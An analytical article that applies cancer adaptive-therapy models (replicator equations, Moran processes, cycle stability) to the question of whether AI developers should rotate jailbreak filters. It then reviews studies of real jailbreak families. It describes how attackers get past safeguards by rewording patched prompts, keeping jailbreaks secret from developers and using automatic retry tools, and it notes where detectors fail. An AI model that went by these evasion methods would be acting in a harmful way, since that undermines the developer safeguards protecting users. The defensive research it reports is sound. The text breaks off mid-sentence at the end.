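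The average pay-off to S in that mixture is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 2.16, so its fitness without drugs is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.16 = 1.116. The same calculation gives 1.064 for R1 and 1.060 for R2, so the ordering that the theorem needs holds. The tumour's average fitness is 1.1052, and the share of S grows at a rate of 0.8 × (1.116 − 1.1052)/1.1052, or 0.0078 (0.78 percentage points) per unit of time. The model's unit of time does not correspond to any particular number of days.

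Repeating the calculation for each phase gives these rates of change, in percentage points per unit of time:

| Phase | Average fitness | S | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 1.1052 | +0.782 | −0.373 | −0.409 |
| Drug 1 | 1.0064 | −0.509 | +0.572 | −0.064 |
| Drug 2 | 1.0060 | −0.477 | −0.060 | +0.537 |

In a very small cycle the shares hardly change, so these rates stay nearly constant and simple arithmetic gives the durations. If the holiday lasts one unit of time, S's share grows by 0.98% and R1's shrinks by 3.73%, so the ratio of S to R1 rises by about 4.7%. Drug 1 lowers that ratio by about 6.4% per unit of time, so it has to run for 4.7/6.4, or about 0.74 units, to reverse the rise.

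By then R2 has lost 0.409 points in the holiday and another 0.047 under drug 1. Drug 2 restores 0.537 points per unit of time, so it must run for about 0.85 units. The durations of holiday, drug 1 and drug 2 are therefore in the ratio 1 : 0.74 : 0.85. As a check, these durations also return S to its start, since it gains 0.782 points in the holiday, then loses 0.377 under drug 1 and 0.405 under drug 2.

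The tumour spends nearly two-fifths of this cycle without any drug. In a longer cycle, the shares move far enough to change the rates, so the treatment's designer would need a computer to follow the curves and find where they cross. The theorem guarantees that the loop closes, but not that a tumour slightly off the path will return to it.

### A type that resists both drugs

Neither theorem covers the case that matters most for jailbreaks, a family that no filter blocks, because every cell type in both models is sensitive to at least one drug. But if continuous use of one drug can release a type that resists it, which was the argument for adding R2, then rotating two drugs can presumably release a type that resists both.

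For a rough estimate, suppose the worked cycle also includes a tiny number of cells that resist both drugs but are otherwise like R2, with a fitness of 1.060 in every phase. During the holiday they are less fit than average, and their share shrinks by about 4% of itself. Under each drug they are fitter than average, and their share grows by about 4% during drug 1 and nearly 5% during drug 2. Over the cycle their share grows by about 4%, so it doubles roughly every 16 cycles while the other three types appear to be under control.

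This cycle would hold back cells that resist both drugs only if their fitness were below about 1.042. Their advantage over the baseline would then be at most 0.042, compared with 0.060 for R2 and 0.116 for S. Resisting both drugs would therefore have to reduce a cell's fitness noticeably more than resisting one. A longer holiday would also help, but the other two phases would have to be lengthened in proportion for the other shares to return to their starting values.

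More types also make the loop harder to close. With three types, the doctor has two independent shares to restore and can adjust two durations after choosing the holiday. With four types, the doctor has three shares to restore, and a very small cycle with only three phases generally cannot restore them all. Vilela and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their method, which is that curves can enclose a region on a flat graph but can pass without meeting in three dimensions. Attackers may well use more than three families of jailbreaks, so a defender would face this harder problem from the start.

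### Shares can return while the total grows

The replicator equations describe only the mix. A tumour that goes from 1,000 cells to 2,000 with the same percentages of S, R1 and R2 has completed a perfect cycle. Dua and colleagues therefore add a separate equation for the tumour's volume, V:

V′ = (F − g)V

Here g is the fitness of the surrounding tissue. The tumour grows when its average fitness is above g and shrinks when it is below g.

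In the worked cycle, average fitness is about 1.105 in the holiday and 1.006 under either drug, which gives a time-weighted average of about 1.044. If g is 1.05, the value that Dua and colleagues use in their growth simulation, the tumour shrinks a little each cycle. If g is 1.04, it grows by about 1% per cycle and doubles after about 60 cycles. The shares return perfectly to their starting values in both cases, so tracking them alone would not show whether the tumour was growing. Similarly, a defender who tracked only the mix of jailbreak families could see the same percentages every month while the number of successful attacks doubled.

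Researchers can get around this by modelling cell numbers, as the Lotka–Volterra equations do. In *Optimal adaptive cancer therapy based on evolutionary game theory*, Li, Tan and Yu (2025) instead keep the replicator equations but count healthy cells as a separate type, so that the size of the cancer is also measured as a share. They then look for treatments that keep that share below a cap.

Even if the total does return, the patient has to live with a tumour of that size until then. Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026) examined the possible harm in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*. They fitted a Lotka–Volterra model to the records of 73 men on intermittent hormone treatment for prostate cancer, then simulated adaptive and continuous treatment. Among the simulations in which the cancer progressed, adaptive therapy delayed progression in about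 95%. They then assumed that any cell on the tumour's surface might spread to another part of the body. Under that assumption, continuous treatment gave a lower risk of spread because it kept the tumour smaller.

For one of the men, the model almost always predicted a relapse. Adaptive therapy delayed progression in every simulation for him, but delayed spread in only about 27% of them. Browning and colleagues chose the rate of spread behind these figures for illustration, and they expect adaptive therapy to look better if the true rate is lower. For filters, the equivalent of that rate is how much harm each successful jailbreak does.

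### When pausing beats continuous treatment

The existence theorems show that a cycle can close, but not that it is better than continuous treatment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this for a single drug in *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy*, using Lotka–Volterra equations. They compared simulations of continuous treatment at the maximum dose with dose skipping, in which the doctor stops the drug when the tumour reaches a set size, called the pause threshold, and resumes it when the tumour is back to its original size. They varied the pause threshold and judged each treatment by how long the tumour took to grow 20% larger than it was at the start.

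In the first tumours studied, every cell crowds both types equally. Whether pausing treatment was better depended most on the tumour's size when treatment began. If the tumour began at more than 60% of its carrying capacity, pausing was better at every threshold. Below 30%, it was better only at well-chosen thresholds, and if such a small tumour also had a relatively high proportion of resistant cells, pausing was worse at every threshold.

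Sensitive cells hold back resistant ones only when room is scarce. With the growth and death rates that Sun and colleagues use, halving a tumour that is at 75% of capacity makes the resistant cells grow about 2.6 times as fast, while halving one at 20% speeds them up by only about 13%. Sparing the sensitive cells in the small tumour therefore does very little to slow the resistant ones, and the doctor gives up some control of the tumour to do it.

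Pausing did best when sensitive cells strongly crowded resistant ones and resistant cells crowded sensitive ones only weakly. When each type crowded its own kind more than the other, all three results were possible. When each type crowded the other more than its own kind, pausing never did better across all thresholds. In such a tumour, a large majority of sensitive cells can eliminate the resistant ones without treatment, so the schedule matters less.

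Where pausing helped, it generally helped most when the doctor stopped the drug almost as soon as the tumour began to shrink, at around 98% of its original size. Sun and colleagues consider this threshold unrealistic because it would require very precise measurements and constant switching. Small changes in the threshold could also sharply raise or lower the benefit, because they changed how many complete cycles fitted in before the tumour progressed.

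Less frequent switching may still work. In *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of model but check the tumour only every 30 days. If the tumour is above a threshold, the patient takes the drug for part of the month. In simulations of one patient, progression came 1,891 days later than with continuous treatment, and 1,123 days later than with the usual rule of stopping when the tumour shrinks to half its original size.

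These are probably best-case figures. Ma and colleagues searched for each patient's best schedule by trying combinations of threshold and treatment length with his own growth rates, which an earlier study had estimated from his blood tests. A doctor starting treatment would not have those estimates yet. Ma and colleagues suggest a standard schedule of 14 days' treatment in every 30, which they expect to help a broad range of patients, but they say that getting the longest delay would require tailoring the schedule to the individual.

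## Do treatment cycles survive chance in a finite population?

A treatment cycle that returns to exactly its starting mixture of cells in the replicator equations will almost never do so in a real tumour, because the equations leave out chance. They treat the share of each cell type as changing smoothly, as if the tumour had infinitely many cells. In a finite tumour, some fit cells die early and some unfit ones happen to divide. These random changes, called population noise, leave the mixture slightly different from the planned one at the end of each cycle.

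Treatment can survive noise, depending mainly on whether the next cycle shrinks or enlarges the resulting deviation from the plan. In simulations, stable cycles, which shrink deviations, stayed close to the plan. Unstable cycles, which enlarge them, broke down after a few repetitions, and making the tumour much larger would delay the breakdown only a little.

### The Moran process

The usual way to add chance to these equations is the Moran process, a random model of a population whose size, N, never changes. According to *Impact of Resistance on Therapeutic Design*, researchers often use it for cancer because cell division and death drive most of a tumour's growth. In the version that Dua and colleagues use for S, R1 and R2 cells, each step works like this:

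1. Calculate the fitness of each type from the current mixture and the drugs in use. The formula is the same as in the replicator model, except that a cell does not count itself among the cells it meets.
2. Pick one cell at random to reproduce, with each cell's chance proportional to its fitness.
3. Pick one cell at random to die, with the same chance for every cell.
4. Replace the dead cell with a copy of the one that reproduced.

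A tumour of 1,000 cells with the mixture from the worked cycle has 800 S, 100 R1 and 100 R2 cells. During a treatment holiday, S cells are fitter, so they have an 80.78% chance of supplying the cell that reproduces, slightly more than their 80% share of the tumour. The number of S cells rises by one if an S cell reproduces and a resistant cell dies, with probability 0.8078 × 0.2, or 0.1616. It falls by one if a resistant cell reproduces and an S cell dies, with probability 0.1922 × 0.8, or 0.1538. Otherwise it stays the same.

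The tumour therefore gains an average of 0.0078 S cells per step. Over 1,000 steps it gains 7.8 cells, or 0.78 percentage points, which matches the adjusted replicator equations' rate for one unit of time in the holiday. So N steps of the Moran process correspond to one unit of time, and the replicator equations describe the average trend, without the random fluctuations.

Noise increases the variance of a type's share x (the square of the standard deviation) by about 2x(1 − x)/N per unit of time. For S cells in the tumour of 1,000, this gives a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, more than twice the expected gain of 0.78. In a tumour of 100,000 cells, the standard deviation is 0.18 points, so the trend is much easier to see.

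The noise shrinks as N increases. Vilela and colleagues cite a general theorem that, over any fixed stretch of time, the probability that the Moran process strays far from the replicator path tends to zero as N grows. Because the theorem covers only a fixed stretch of time, it does not guarantee that a tumour of a given size will stay near the path if the doctor repeats the cycle indefinitely.

### Breakdown after about three loops

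Dua and colleagues took a cycle that closes exactly in the replicator equations, starting from 80% S, 10% R1 and 10% R2. They then repeated the same drug schedule in a Moran process with 100,000 cells and ran the simulation 10,000 times.

After one loop, the average tumour was close to the plan, with 78.4% S and 10.6% R1, but individual tumours varied more. The main measure of spread is the standard deviation in the direction in which the final mixtures differed most. It was 0.040 (about four percentage points) after one loop, and 0.072, 0.112, 0.184 and 0.261 after loops two to five. The variance grew by a factor of about 2.5 per loop.

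For the first few loops, the final mixtures had a roughly bell-shaped distribution around the planned mixture. By the third, some tumours had lost a cell type entirely or been filled by one. In the fourth and fifth loops, tumours accumulated at two extremes, all S and all R1. A tumour that is all R1 has undergone competitive release, which the cycle was supposed to prevent.

The researchers also varied how the two drugs interact. They did this by adding a term to the weight that controls the fitness of S cells:

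w₁ = w₀(1 − C₁ − C₂ − eC₁C₂)

If e is positive, the drugs together suppress S cells more than the sum of their separate effects (synergy), and if e is negative, they suppress them less (antagonism). The variance grew by a factor of about 2.8 per loop with e = 0.3 and 2.4 with e = −0.3, so synergy made the breakdown slightly faster, even though doctors often look for drugs that reinforce each other. The extra term disappears when C₁ or C₂ is zero, so e would make no difference to a strict rotation, in which a patient never receives both drugs at once.

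Chance disrupted tumour size less than it disrupted the mixture of cells. Differences in volume among 100 simulated tumours widened over time, but Dua and colleagues thought they were smaller than might be expected from the exponential spread. They therefore suggest that repeated cycles might still delay resistance in many patients, even after the cycles stop returning the tumour to its starting mixture.

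However, the consequences for a patient depend on which type takes over. As a rough guide from the worked cycle, with the surrounding tissue's fitness at 1.05, a tumour of only S cells would shrink by about 3% per cycle, because both drugs work on it. A tumour of only R1 cells would grow by about 6%, and one of only R2 cells by nearly 10%. An average across patients could therefore look acceptable while some were doing badly.

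### Is a disturbed cycle still better than standard treatment?

A cycle that eventually breaks down could still be worth using if the alternatives fail sooner. *Stochastic competitive release and adaptive chemotherapy* (2023) modelled this with one drug and healthy, sensitive and resistant cells. In Moran processes with 10,000 to 50,000 cells, the variance grew more slowly than the square of the number of rounds until the cycle began to break down. The adaptive schedule still delayed resistance longer than maximum-dose treatment or continuous low doses.

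*Stochastic multidrug adaptive chemotherapy control of competitive release in tumors*, a doctoral thesis by Park (2022), gives more detail on the same kind of model. Park ran each simulation 1,000 times, starting from a population in which 90% of the cells were sensitive, 6% resistant and 4% healthy. The final mixtures stopped clustering around the starting mixture in the third round with 10,000 cells and in the fourth with 50,000, so having five times as many cells delayed this by only one round.

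Park counted a run as a success if, after four rounds, the cancer had not filled the whole population and sensitive cells made up no more than 99% of it. With 50,000 cells, nearly every run on the adaptive schedule succeeded. Low-dose treatment never succeeded, and maximum-dose treatment never succeeded in populations larger than about 20,000.

This comparison is rather generous to the adaptive schedule. Park had designed it for that exact starting mixture, and gave all three schedules the same total dose. The patient on "maximum-dose" treatment therefore took the drug for less than half of each round and then had a break, instead of continuing at the highest dose a patient can tolerate.

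Chance can also make adaptive therapy worse than continuous treatment. *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* reports this for some simulated patients when cells are represented individually and given positions in space, but never in the equations it uses for comparison. In most of these cases, continuous treatment delayed progression for longer but did not cure the patient. Such failures were less common in simulations with more cells and more common when resistance caused a greater loss of fitness. A loss of fitness that helps adaptive therapy on average can therefore also make its results less predictable.

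### Instability without any noise

Dua and colleagues concluded that a repeatable cycle would need a highly accurate tumour model and accurate measurements of each type's share. Vilela and colleagues disagreed about why the cycle broke down. They argued that it was already unstable, and that noise only supplied the small deviations that the cycle then enlarged.

One can test whether a cycle is unstable without simulating chance, by starting the replicator equations slightly away from the planned mixture and repeating the treatment. In one of the cycles that Vilela and colleagues designed, the path drifted far from the planned loop, while in another it moved back towards it. They found both stable and unstable cycles in the replicator equations and in the Lotka–Volterra equations.

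Next they added noise and ran 1,000 simulations for each cycle, first for one pass through the cycle with 1,000 and 10,000 cells, then for up to ten passes with 10,000 cells. In the replicator model, stability made hardly any difference after one pass. The standard deviation of the S share was 0.029 for the stable cycle and 0.030 for the unstable one with 10,000 cells, and 0.091 and 0.097 with 1,000 cells.

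The difference appeared when they repeated the cycles. These are the standard deviations for the number of sensitive cells in the Lotka–Volterra versions, measured in units in which the planned number at the start is 0.6:

| Cycles completed | Stable cycle | Unstable cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.247 |
| 10 | 0.146 | 0.480 |

Between the fifth and tenth cycles, the spread grew by 11% in the stable case and nearly doubled in the unstable one. (The total number of cells is not constant in the Lotka–Volterra equations, so the researchers added a fictitious cell type to convert them into a Moran process. N is then a measure of how strong the noise is, not a count of real cells.)

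These results are good evidence that instability, rather than noise alone, causes the rapid breakdown. They are weaker evidence that doctors could find stable cycles for real tumours, because the stable replicator cycle needed a different pay-off table, which Vilela and colleagues chose themselves. That table also breaks the ordering that Dua and colleagues consider realistic for cancer, in which two resistant cells of the same type benefit more from meeting than two sensitive cells do.

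The stable Lotka–Volterra cycle seems more realistic than the unstable one. It uses crowding values from the Moffitt team's model of prostate cancer, in which each type crowds its own kind more than the other. To get an unstable cycle, the researchers had to invent stronger crowding between the types. But the Moffitt values are also modelling assumptions, and a cycle also depends on what the second drug does.

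### A rule for how the spread grows

A simple rule accounts for most of these results. Suppose that one cycle multiplies any small deviation from the plan by m. A standard deviation of s then becomes ms, so the variance is multiplied by m². New noise also arises during the cycle. It is independent of the old deviation, so its variance can simply be added. If Vₙ is the variance after n cycles, then

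Vₙ₊₁ = m²Vₙ + c/N

where c depends on the length of the cycle and the mixtures it passes through, but not on the number of cells. The one-cycle results of Vilela and colleagues support the last term. Cutting the population from 10,000 to 1,000 should multiply the standard deviation by the square root of ten, about 3.2, and in their simulations it rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.2 for the S share.

When m is more than 1, the variance soon grows almost exponentially. Dua and colleagues report that its logarithm rose by 0.936 per loop, so each loop multiplied the variance by 2.55 and the standard deviation by about 1.6. A tumour with ten times as many cells begins with a tenth of the variance, but at this rate it reaches the smaller tumour's starting variance after about 2.5 loops (ln(10)/0.936).

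A multiplier of 1.6 is probably a little too high, because the published rate includes the new noise added in each loop as well as the growth of old deviations. With m = 1.5 and the observed spread after one loop, the rule gives 0.072, 0.115, 0.178 and 0.269 for the next four loops, very close to the simulated figures. A tenfold increase in N then delays the breakdown by nearly three loops, which is still not much. Increasing the population from 100,000 cells to a billion would delay it from about the third loop to the 13th or 14th.

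When m is exactly 1, deviations persist without growing. The variance increases by the same amount in every cycle, so a tumour ten times as large can go through ten times as many cycles before reaching a given spread. When m is less than 1, the variance levels off at

(c/N)/(1 − m²)

If m is 0.8, for example, the standard deviation never rises above about 1.7 times its value after one cycle. (A tumour with three types has two independent shares, so a full calculation needs two multipliers. The larger one matters more in the long run.)

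The multiplier can differ a great deal between cycles even when the pay-offs are the same. Park tested two cycles with 50,000 cells and the pay-offs of Dua and colleagues. One gave the drugs separately, and the other gave a mixture of both in each treatment phase. The spread grew from 0.021 after one round to 0.124 after eight with the separate schedule, and from 0.016 to 0.280 with the mixed one.

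Fitting the rule to these figures gives a multiplier of about 1.2 for the separate schedule and about 1.5 for the mixed one until the later rounds, when tumours reach the limits of 0% and 100% and the spread can no longer grow as fast. Dua and colleagues thought their results did not depend crucially on which closed cycle they chose. Park's figures suggest the choice matters quite a lot, though both cycles are unstable.

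The rule may also explain why researchers describe the growth differently. When the multiplier is only slightly above 1, the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of cycles at first, and exponentially later. Over four or eight rounds, this growth is hard to tell apart from the power law in the number of rounds that Park fitted.

### Checking the worked cycle by hand

Vilela and colleagues did not simulate the exact cycle that Dua and colleagues used. They inferred that it seemed to be unstable because the pay-offs were equivalent to those in their own unstable example. The worked cycle starts from the same mixture as Dua and colleagues' cycle, so it allows a more direct check.

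The check relies on a conjecture by Vilela and colleagues, who propose replacing the changing treatment with its average over time. If the averaged equations have a mixture at which all types coexist, the cycle should be stable when small deviations from that mixture shrink and unstable when they grow. Their simulated examples fit this conjecture, but they have not proved it. The nearest theorem they found, for Lotka–Volterra equations with repeating conditions, does not strictly apply because it assumes that conditions change smoothly, whereas drugs in these models switch on and off abruptly. For very short cycles, in which the shares barely change, averaging is a standard approximation.

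In the worked cycle, a type's fitness exceeds the baseline of 1 only during the holiday and under a drug it resists. The adjusted equations divide by the tumour's average fitness, so we must divide each phase's duration by the average fitness in that phase. After this correction, the holiday counts for 36.4% of the cycle, drug 1 for 29.6% and drug 2 for 34.0%.

The averaged advantages are then:

- S: 0.116 × 36.4% = 0.042
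- R1: 0.064 × 66.0% = 0.042
- R2: 0.060 × 70.4% = 0.042

They are equal, as they must be if the cycle returns every share to its start.

Suppose chance raises the S share from 80% to 81%, and R1 and R2 each lose half a percentage point. All three types get slightly lower pay-offs, because every type in this model benefits less from meeting S cells than from meeting resistant ones. The average pay-off falls from 2.16 to 2.152 for S, from 1.64 to 1.633 for R1 and from 1.60 to 1.595 for R2. The fall in each type's averaged fitness is the fall in its average pay-off multiplied by w₀ (0.1) and by the fraction of the cycle in which its pay-offs count. The table also shows this calculation for the stable cycle of Vilela and colleagues, which starts from 30% S, 20% R1 and 50% R2.

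| Type | Fall in fitness, worked cycle | Fall in fitness, stable cycle |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.00029 | 0.00033 |
| R1 | 0.00046 | 0.00010 |
| R2 | 0.00035 | 0.00011 |

In the worked cycle, S cells lose less fitness than either rival. This leaves them fitter than average, so their share rises further above 80%. If chance had lowered their share instead, the same arithmetic shows that it would keep falling. A fuller calculation that allows for any small change in the three shares also shows the mixture spiralling away from the plan.

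S cells lose least, even though their pay-off falls the most, because their pay-offs count for only about a third of the cycle. Both drugs suppress them the rest of the time. The change in the mixture affects resistant cells for about twice as long.

In the stable cycle, S cells lose about three times as much fitness as their rivals, so the extra percentage point tends to disappear. Resistant cells do almost as well among S cells as among each other, and an increase in S hardly affects them. More generally, a cycle is stable only if each type does relatively worse as it becomes more common. The Lotka–Volterra examples show the same pattern, since cells in the stable one mainly crowd their own kind.

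This calculation supports Vilela and colleagues' explanation, but it applies only to a very short cycle. In a longer cycle, the shares change enough to alter the pay-offs along the way, so the multiplier of 1.5 or 1.6 has to come from simulation.

### Why one type eventually takes over

Even a stable cycle can't keep all three types in a Moran process forever. Sooner or later one type will make up the whole population, which biologists call fixation.

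A type with no cells left cannot reproduce, and the process has no other way of bringing it back. From any mixture, there is some chance, however small, that all the cells of one type die without reproducing. Suppose this chance is at least one in a million in every cycle. The probability that all three types survive is then at most about 37% after a million cycles and about 0.005% after ten million, and it approaches zero as the cycles continue. Once one type has gone, the same argument applies to the remaining two.

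By the variance rule, the number of cycles before breakdown increases only with the logarithm of the number of cells, N, if the cycle is unstable, and roughly in proportion to N if the multiplier is 1. For stable cycles, Vilela and colleagues conjecture that the average time to fixation increases exponentially with N. If so, doubling the number of cells would roughly square the waiting time, for example from 1,000 cycles to a million.

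They base this conjecture on a proven result for Moran processes with two types that can coexist stably. Their simulations are consistent with it, since they never saw fixation in a stable cycle with a large N. But the simulations were too short to measure the waiting time or how it changes with the number of cells. If the conjecture is right, a patient with a large tumour and a stable cycle would die of something else long before fixation.

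Fixation is also permanent only if no lost type can return. In a real tumour, a mutation could recreate a resistant type that had died out. A jailbreak family could return even more easily, because people can save old prompts and try them again years later. So one family's dominance need not be permanent. But new families can also enter.

### Following a timetable or correcting the course

The failure of the simulated schedules is less surprising given that their timing was fixed in advance. Dua and colleagues calculated the timing from the replicator equations and repeated it in every tumour, however the mixture had changed. Park did the same. A doctor following such a timetable would be giving intermittent therapy, with treatment breaks at fixed times, although these researchers call their schedules adaptive. Dua and colleagues acknowledge that one timetable for everyone is far more practical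 than a separate one for each tumour, but that its timing is not exactly right for any of them.

A doctor who could measure the mixture at the end of each cycle could do better, for example by calculating a new cycle that starts from that mixture and returns to it. The existence theorem allows this as long as the mixture still meets the theorem's condition on the three types' fitness. The old deviation would then stay about the same size, so the multiplier would be about 1. If each loop added the same noise as in the simulations of Dua and colleagues, the spread after five loops would be about 0.09 instead of 0.261.

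Steering back towards the original mixture would work better still. Suppose a cycle would normally multiply deviations by 1.5, and the doctor adjusts the drug durations to remove half of the resulting deviation. The multiplier falls to 0.75, and the spread levels off at about 0.06. An unstable cycle can therefore be usable if the doctor keeps correcting it. But the doctor has to measure the mixture to make these corrections, and measurement errors add more deviation.

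For jailbreaks, N would be the number of attackers or of their attempts, which might be very large for a popular service. But if most attackers copy what a few skilled people discover, chance events among those few could shift the whole mix, making it as noisy as a much smaller population. Rotating filters on fixed dates would not correct such shifts. Switching on the filter for whichever family is currently most common would instead put each blockable family at a disadvantage as it spread. This kind of feedback makes a cycle stable, but it would not act on a family that no filter blocks.

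## Do jailbreak families compete with one another as cells do?

There is little evidence that jailbreak families compete with one another as cells do. Several families were in use at the same time for most of 2023, and researchers who have tracked real jailbreaks have not reported one family growing because a filter stopped another.

If families merely coexist, switching a filter off lets more attacks through and gains the defender nothing.

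### What could be scarce?

Jailbreaks don't compete for room as cells do, since anyone can keep a hundred of them in a file. If families compete, it must be for people's attention, attempts, or time spent developing new jailbreaks.

*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* uses a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations to model public topics as species competing for attention. A topic's growth is slowed both by older material on the same topic and by material on other topics. But *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* points out that one popular item sometimes makes others more popular, as when a bestseller draws attention to an unusual genre. Similarly, someone who visits a forum to find a famous jailbreak will see the others posted there. If that effect is strong enough, leaving the famous one unblocked would help its rivals.

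Attempts are limited too, but one attempt can use several techniques, and jailbreak families used in the same prompt don't compete for that attempt. In the challenge data behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most conversations combined more than one technique, and role-play appeared 331 times alongside another.

Whether jailbreak families compete also depends on why people try them. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity or for fun. Someone who wants one particular answer will probably stop at the first jailbreak that works, but someone who is curious may try them all.

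Development time is perhaps the best candidate for a resource that jailbreak families compete for, because few people seem to put much of it in. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks online. About 79% had done so only once, while 28 had continued for more than 100 days. If those few people already have a jailbreak that works, they have less reason to look for a new one. Nobody seems to have measured whether their search slows down.

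### Copying, modifying and designing

Jailbreaks spread in three ways, and competition is not equally plausible in all of them.

Jailbreaks come closest to dividing like cells when people copy public prompts. Computer Weekly reports that Google's threat researchers saw a "handful" of hackers trying well-known jailbreaks on its Gemini model, including one group that pasted in public prompts and added its own instructions. People like this use what is easy to find, so if a popular jailbreak works, they may never come across an obscure one. Leaving the popular one open could plausibly keep the obscure one from spreading.

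Modifying a prompt is more like mutation, except that a person can see that a prompt has failed and try a new version within minutes. Shen and colleagues tested rewording after OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had cut the success rate of the best prompt from the main families to 48%. Automatic rewording raised it to as much as 86%, and it usually took fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the original. So when a filter stops a popular prompt, the replacement may well be a close variant of it. That would make the filter less effective, but not because suppressing one family had allowed another to spread.

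Designing a jailbreak against a known filter has no real counterpart in a tumour, because mutations are not directed at a drug. In competitive release, the resistant type exists before the drug is given, whereas a designer may create a resistant jailbreak family *because* the filter exists. In either case, a defender watching the traffic would see a new family rise soon after a filter was switched on. Leaving an old family unblocked might make designing a new one less worthwhile, but it would not stop someone who enjoys the challenge.

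### Popularity estimated from votes

Piet and colleagues' JailbreaksOverTime dataset seems the obvious place to look for competition between jailbreak families. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and its charts show different jailbreaks rising and falling over those months.

However, these are not counts of the jailbreaks people used. About 3,000 come from a simulation based on votes at JailbreakChat, a website where users rated one another's prompts. The researchers took 76 prompts from archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, on average, they imitated a novice, who picks a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes. Otherwise they imitated an experienced user, who favours prompts that are gaining votes quickly. The other 900 or so come from Shen and colleagues' collection, after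 much relabelling.

This method makes prompts look as if they compete even if they don't. Suppose prompt A has 300 net votes and prompt B has 100. A simulated novice picks A 75% of the time. If B then gains 200 votes, A's share falls to 50%, although A has lost no votes. Piet and colleagues also ignored each prompt's votes before the day its total peaked, and treated that day as its first appearance. This is a reasonable way to mark when a prompt went viral, but it removes the slow early growth that might have shown a popular rival holding the prompt back.

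The dataset is much better evidence about detection, which is what the researchers built it for. To keep their detector current as jailbreaks changed, they retrained it every week, using its own judgments as the labels. Over the whole period, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Retraining on human labels for every request did no better.

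Piet and colleagues say this worked because the jailbreaks in their data evolved gradually, so last week's detector could still recognise most of this week's. The retrained detector failed when the change was abrupt. Against two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were not in the dataset, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which swaps ten other harmful requests into a suspected jailbreak and checks whether the model answers those too, caught 51% and 79%.

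Attackers were not reacting to the retrained detector either, so the result shows only that a filter can keep up with changes it does not cause. In real use, attackers would make some of their changes in response to the filter.

### Families side by side in 2023

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. They then grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 "communities". These groups of texts are roughly what a defender would call families, though grouping by wording doesn't always match grouping by technique.

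About 91% of families had fewer than nine prompts, and on average these small families reached two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families reached seven sources and lasted 208 days on average. New jailbreaks typically started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later, though from September 2023 the websites supplied most of the new prompts.

The earliest and most widely spread family, which the researchers call "Basic", first appeared in January 2023 and was last seen in October. They suggest that continued patching killed it off. A more elaborate family, "Advanced", appeared a month after Basic, and the two were around together for eight months. Advanced attracted a lot of attention after Basic, but given this overlap, the old family did not simply make way for the new. In mid-August 2023, ten of the 11 large families were between their first and last recorded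 dates.

The dates when jailbreak families first and last appeared look much more like coexistence than takeover, and they suggest that no popular family came close to driving out the rest. The families could still be competing, because two species can coexist in the Lotka–Volterra equations while each keeps the other's numbers down. The dates are too crude to detect that kind of competition.

One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The researchers suggest, from reading the posts, that the delay was partly deliberate, since people had asked others not to share the prompts publicly in case developers noticed them. This kind of suppression differs from crowding. If using a jailbreak openly risks getting it patched, people who have a secret one may save it while a public one still works. If a filter then stopped the public one, they would start using the secret one, though they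 could already have used it whenever a request mattered enough to them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies use far more data but reveal less about families. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations with chatbots. In the subset that allowed comparisons over time, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. This is some evidence against a constant escalation in attacks. But the researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages were toxic, regardless of technique, so the data cannot show one technique replacing another. Their measure also misses politely worded jailbreaks and includes plain insults.

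The closest evidence of displacement comes from cybercrime forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) read thousands of forum discussions about AI for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* and later extended their data to July 2026. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main commercial models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to sharing established jailbreaks for open models, which stay "frozen in time" and can be run on people's own computers. These models are slower and generally much worse than the commercial ones.

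So these attackers moved to another model rather than to another jailbreak family. When a drug kills some of the cells in a tumour, the surviving cells can grow into the space. But an attacker frustrated by a filter may leave, and then no other family grows in place of the blocked one. That would make it safer to block everything, at least for the developer whose model they left.

Some users stayed, and Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaking remained a major concern on the forums in 2026 and that the methods had become more elaborate. Stevens, writing for the security company Bitsight, describes a similar trend in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, with some users moving from fixed prompts to tools that retry automatically and test several models. Forum posts are a biased sample, though, because anyone with a good jailbreak has a reason to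 keep it secret. Public evidence is also getting harder to collect. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had banned its main jailbreaking community, which had over 229,000 users.

### Old jailbreaks can come back

In the basic Moran process, a lost type never returns, but people do go back to saved jailbreaks. Stevens reports, in research covering July 2025 to July 2026, that prompts from 2023 were still circulating. Anyone who wanted to try them could, though they may not have worked on current models.

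It is easy to add such returns to the model. Suppose that at each step there is a small probability u that the new arrival is an old jailbreak from an archive, instead of a copy of one already in use. To keep things simple, suppose also that there are only two families, equally successful and equally likely to come out of the archive. In a large population of size N, the long-run probability of finding one family at a share x is then roughly proportional to

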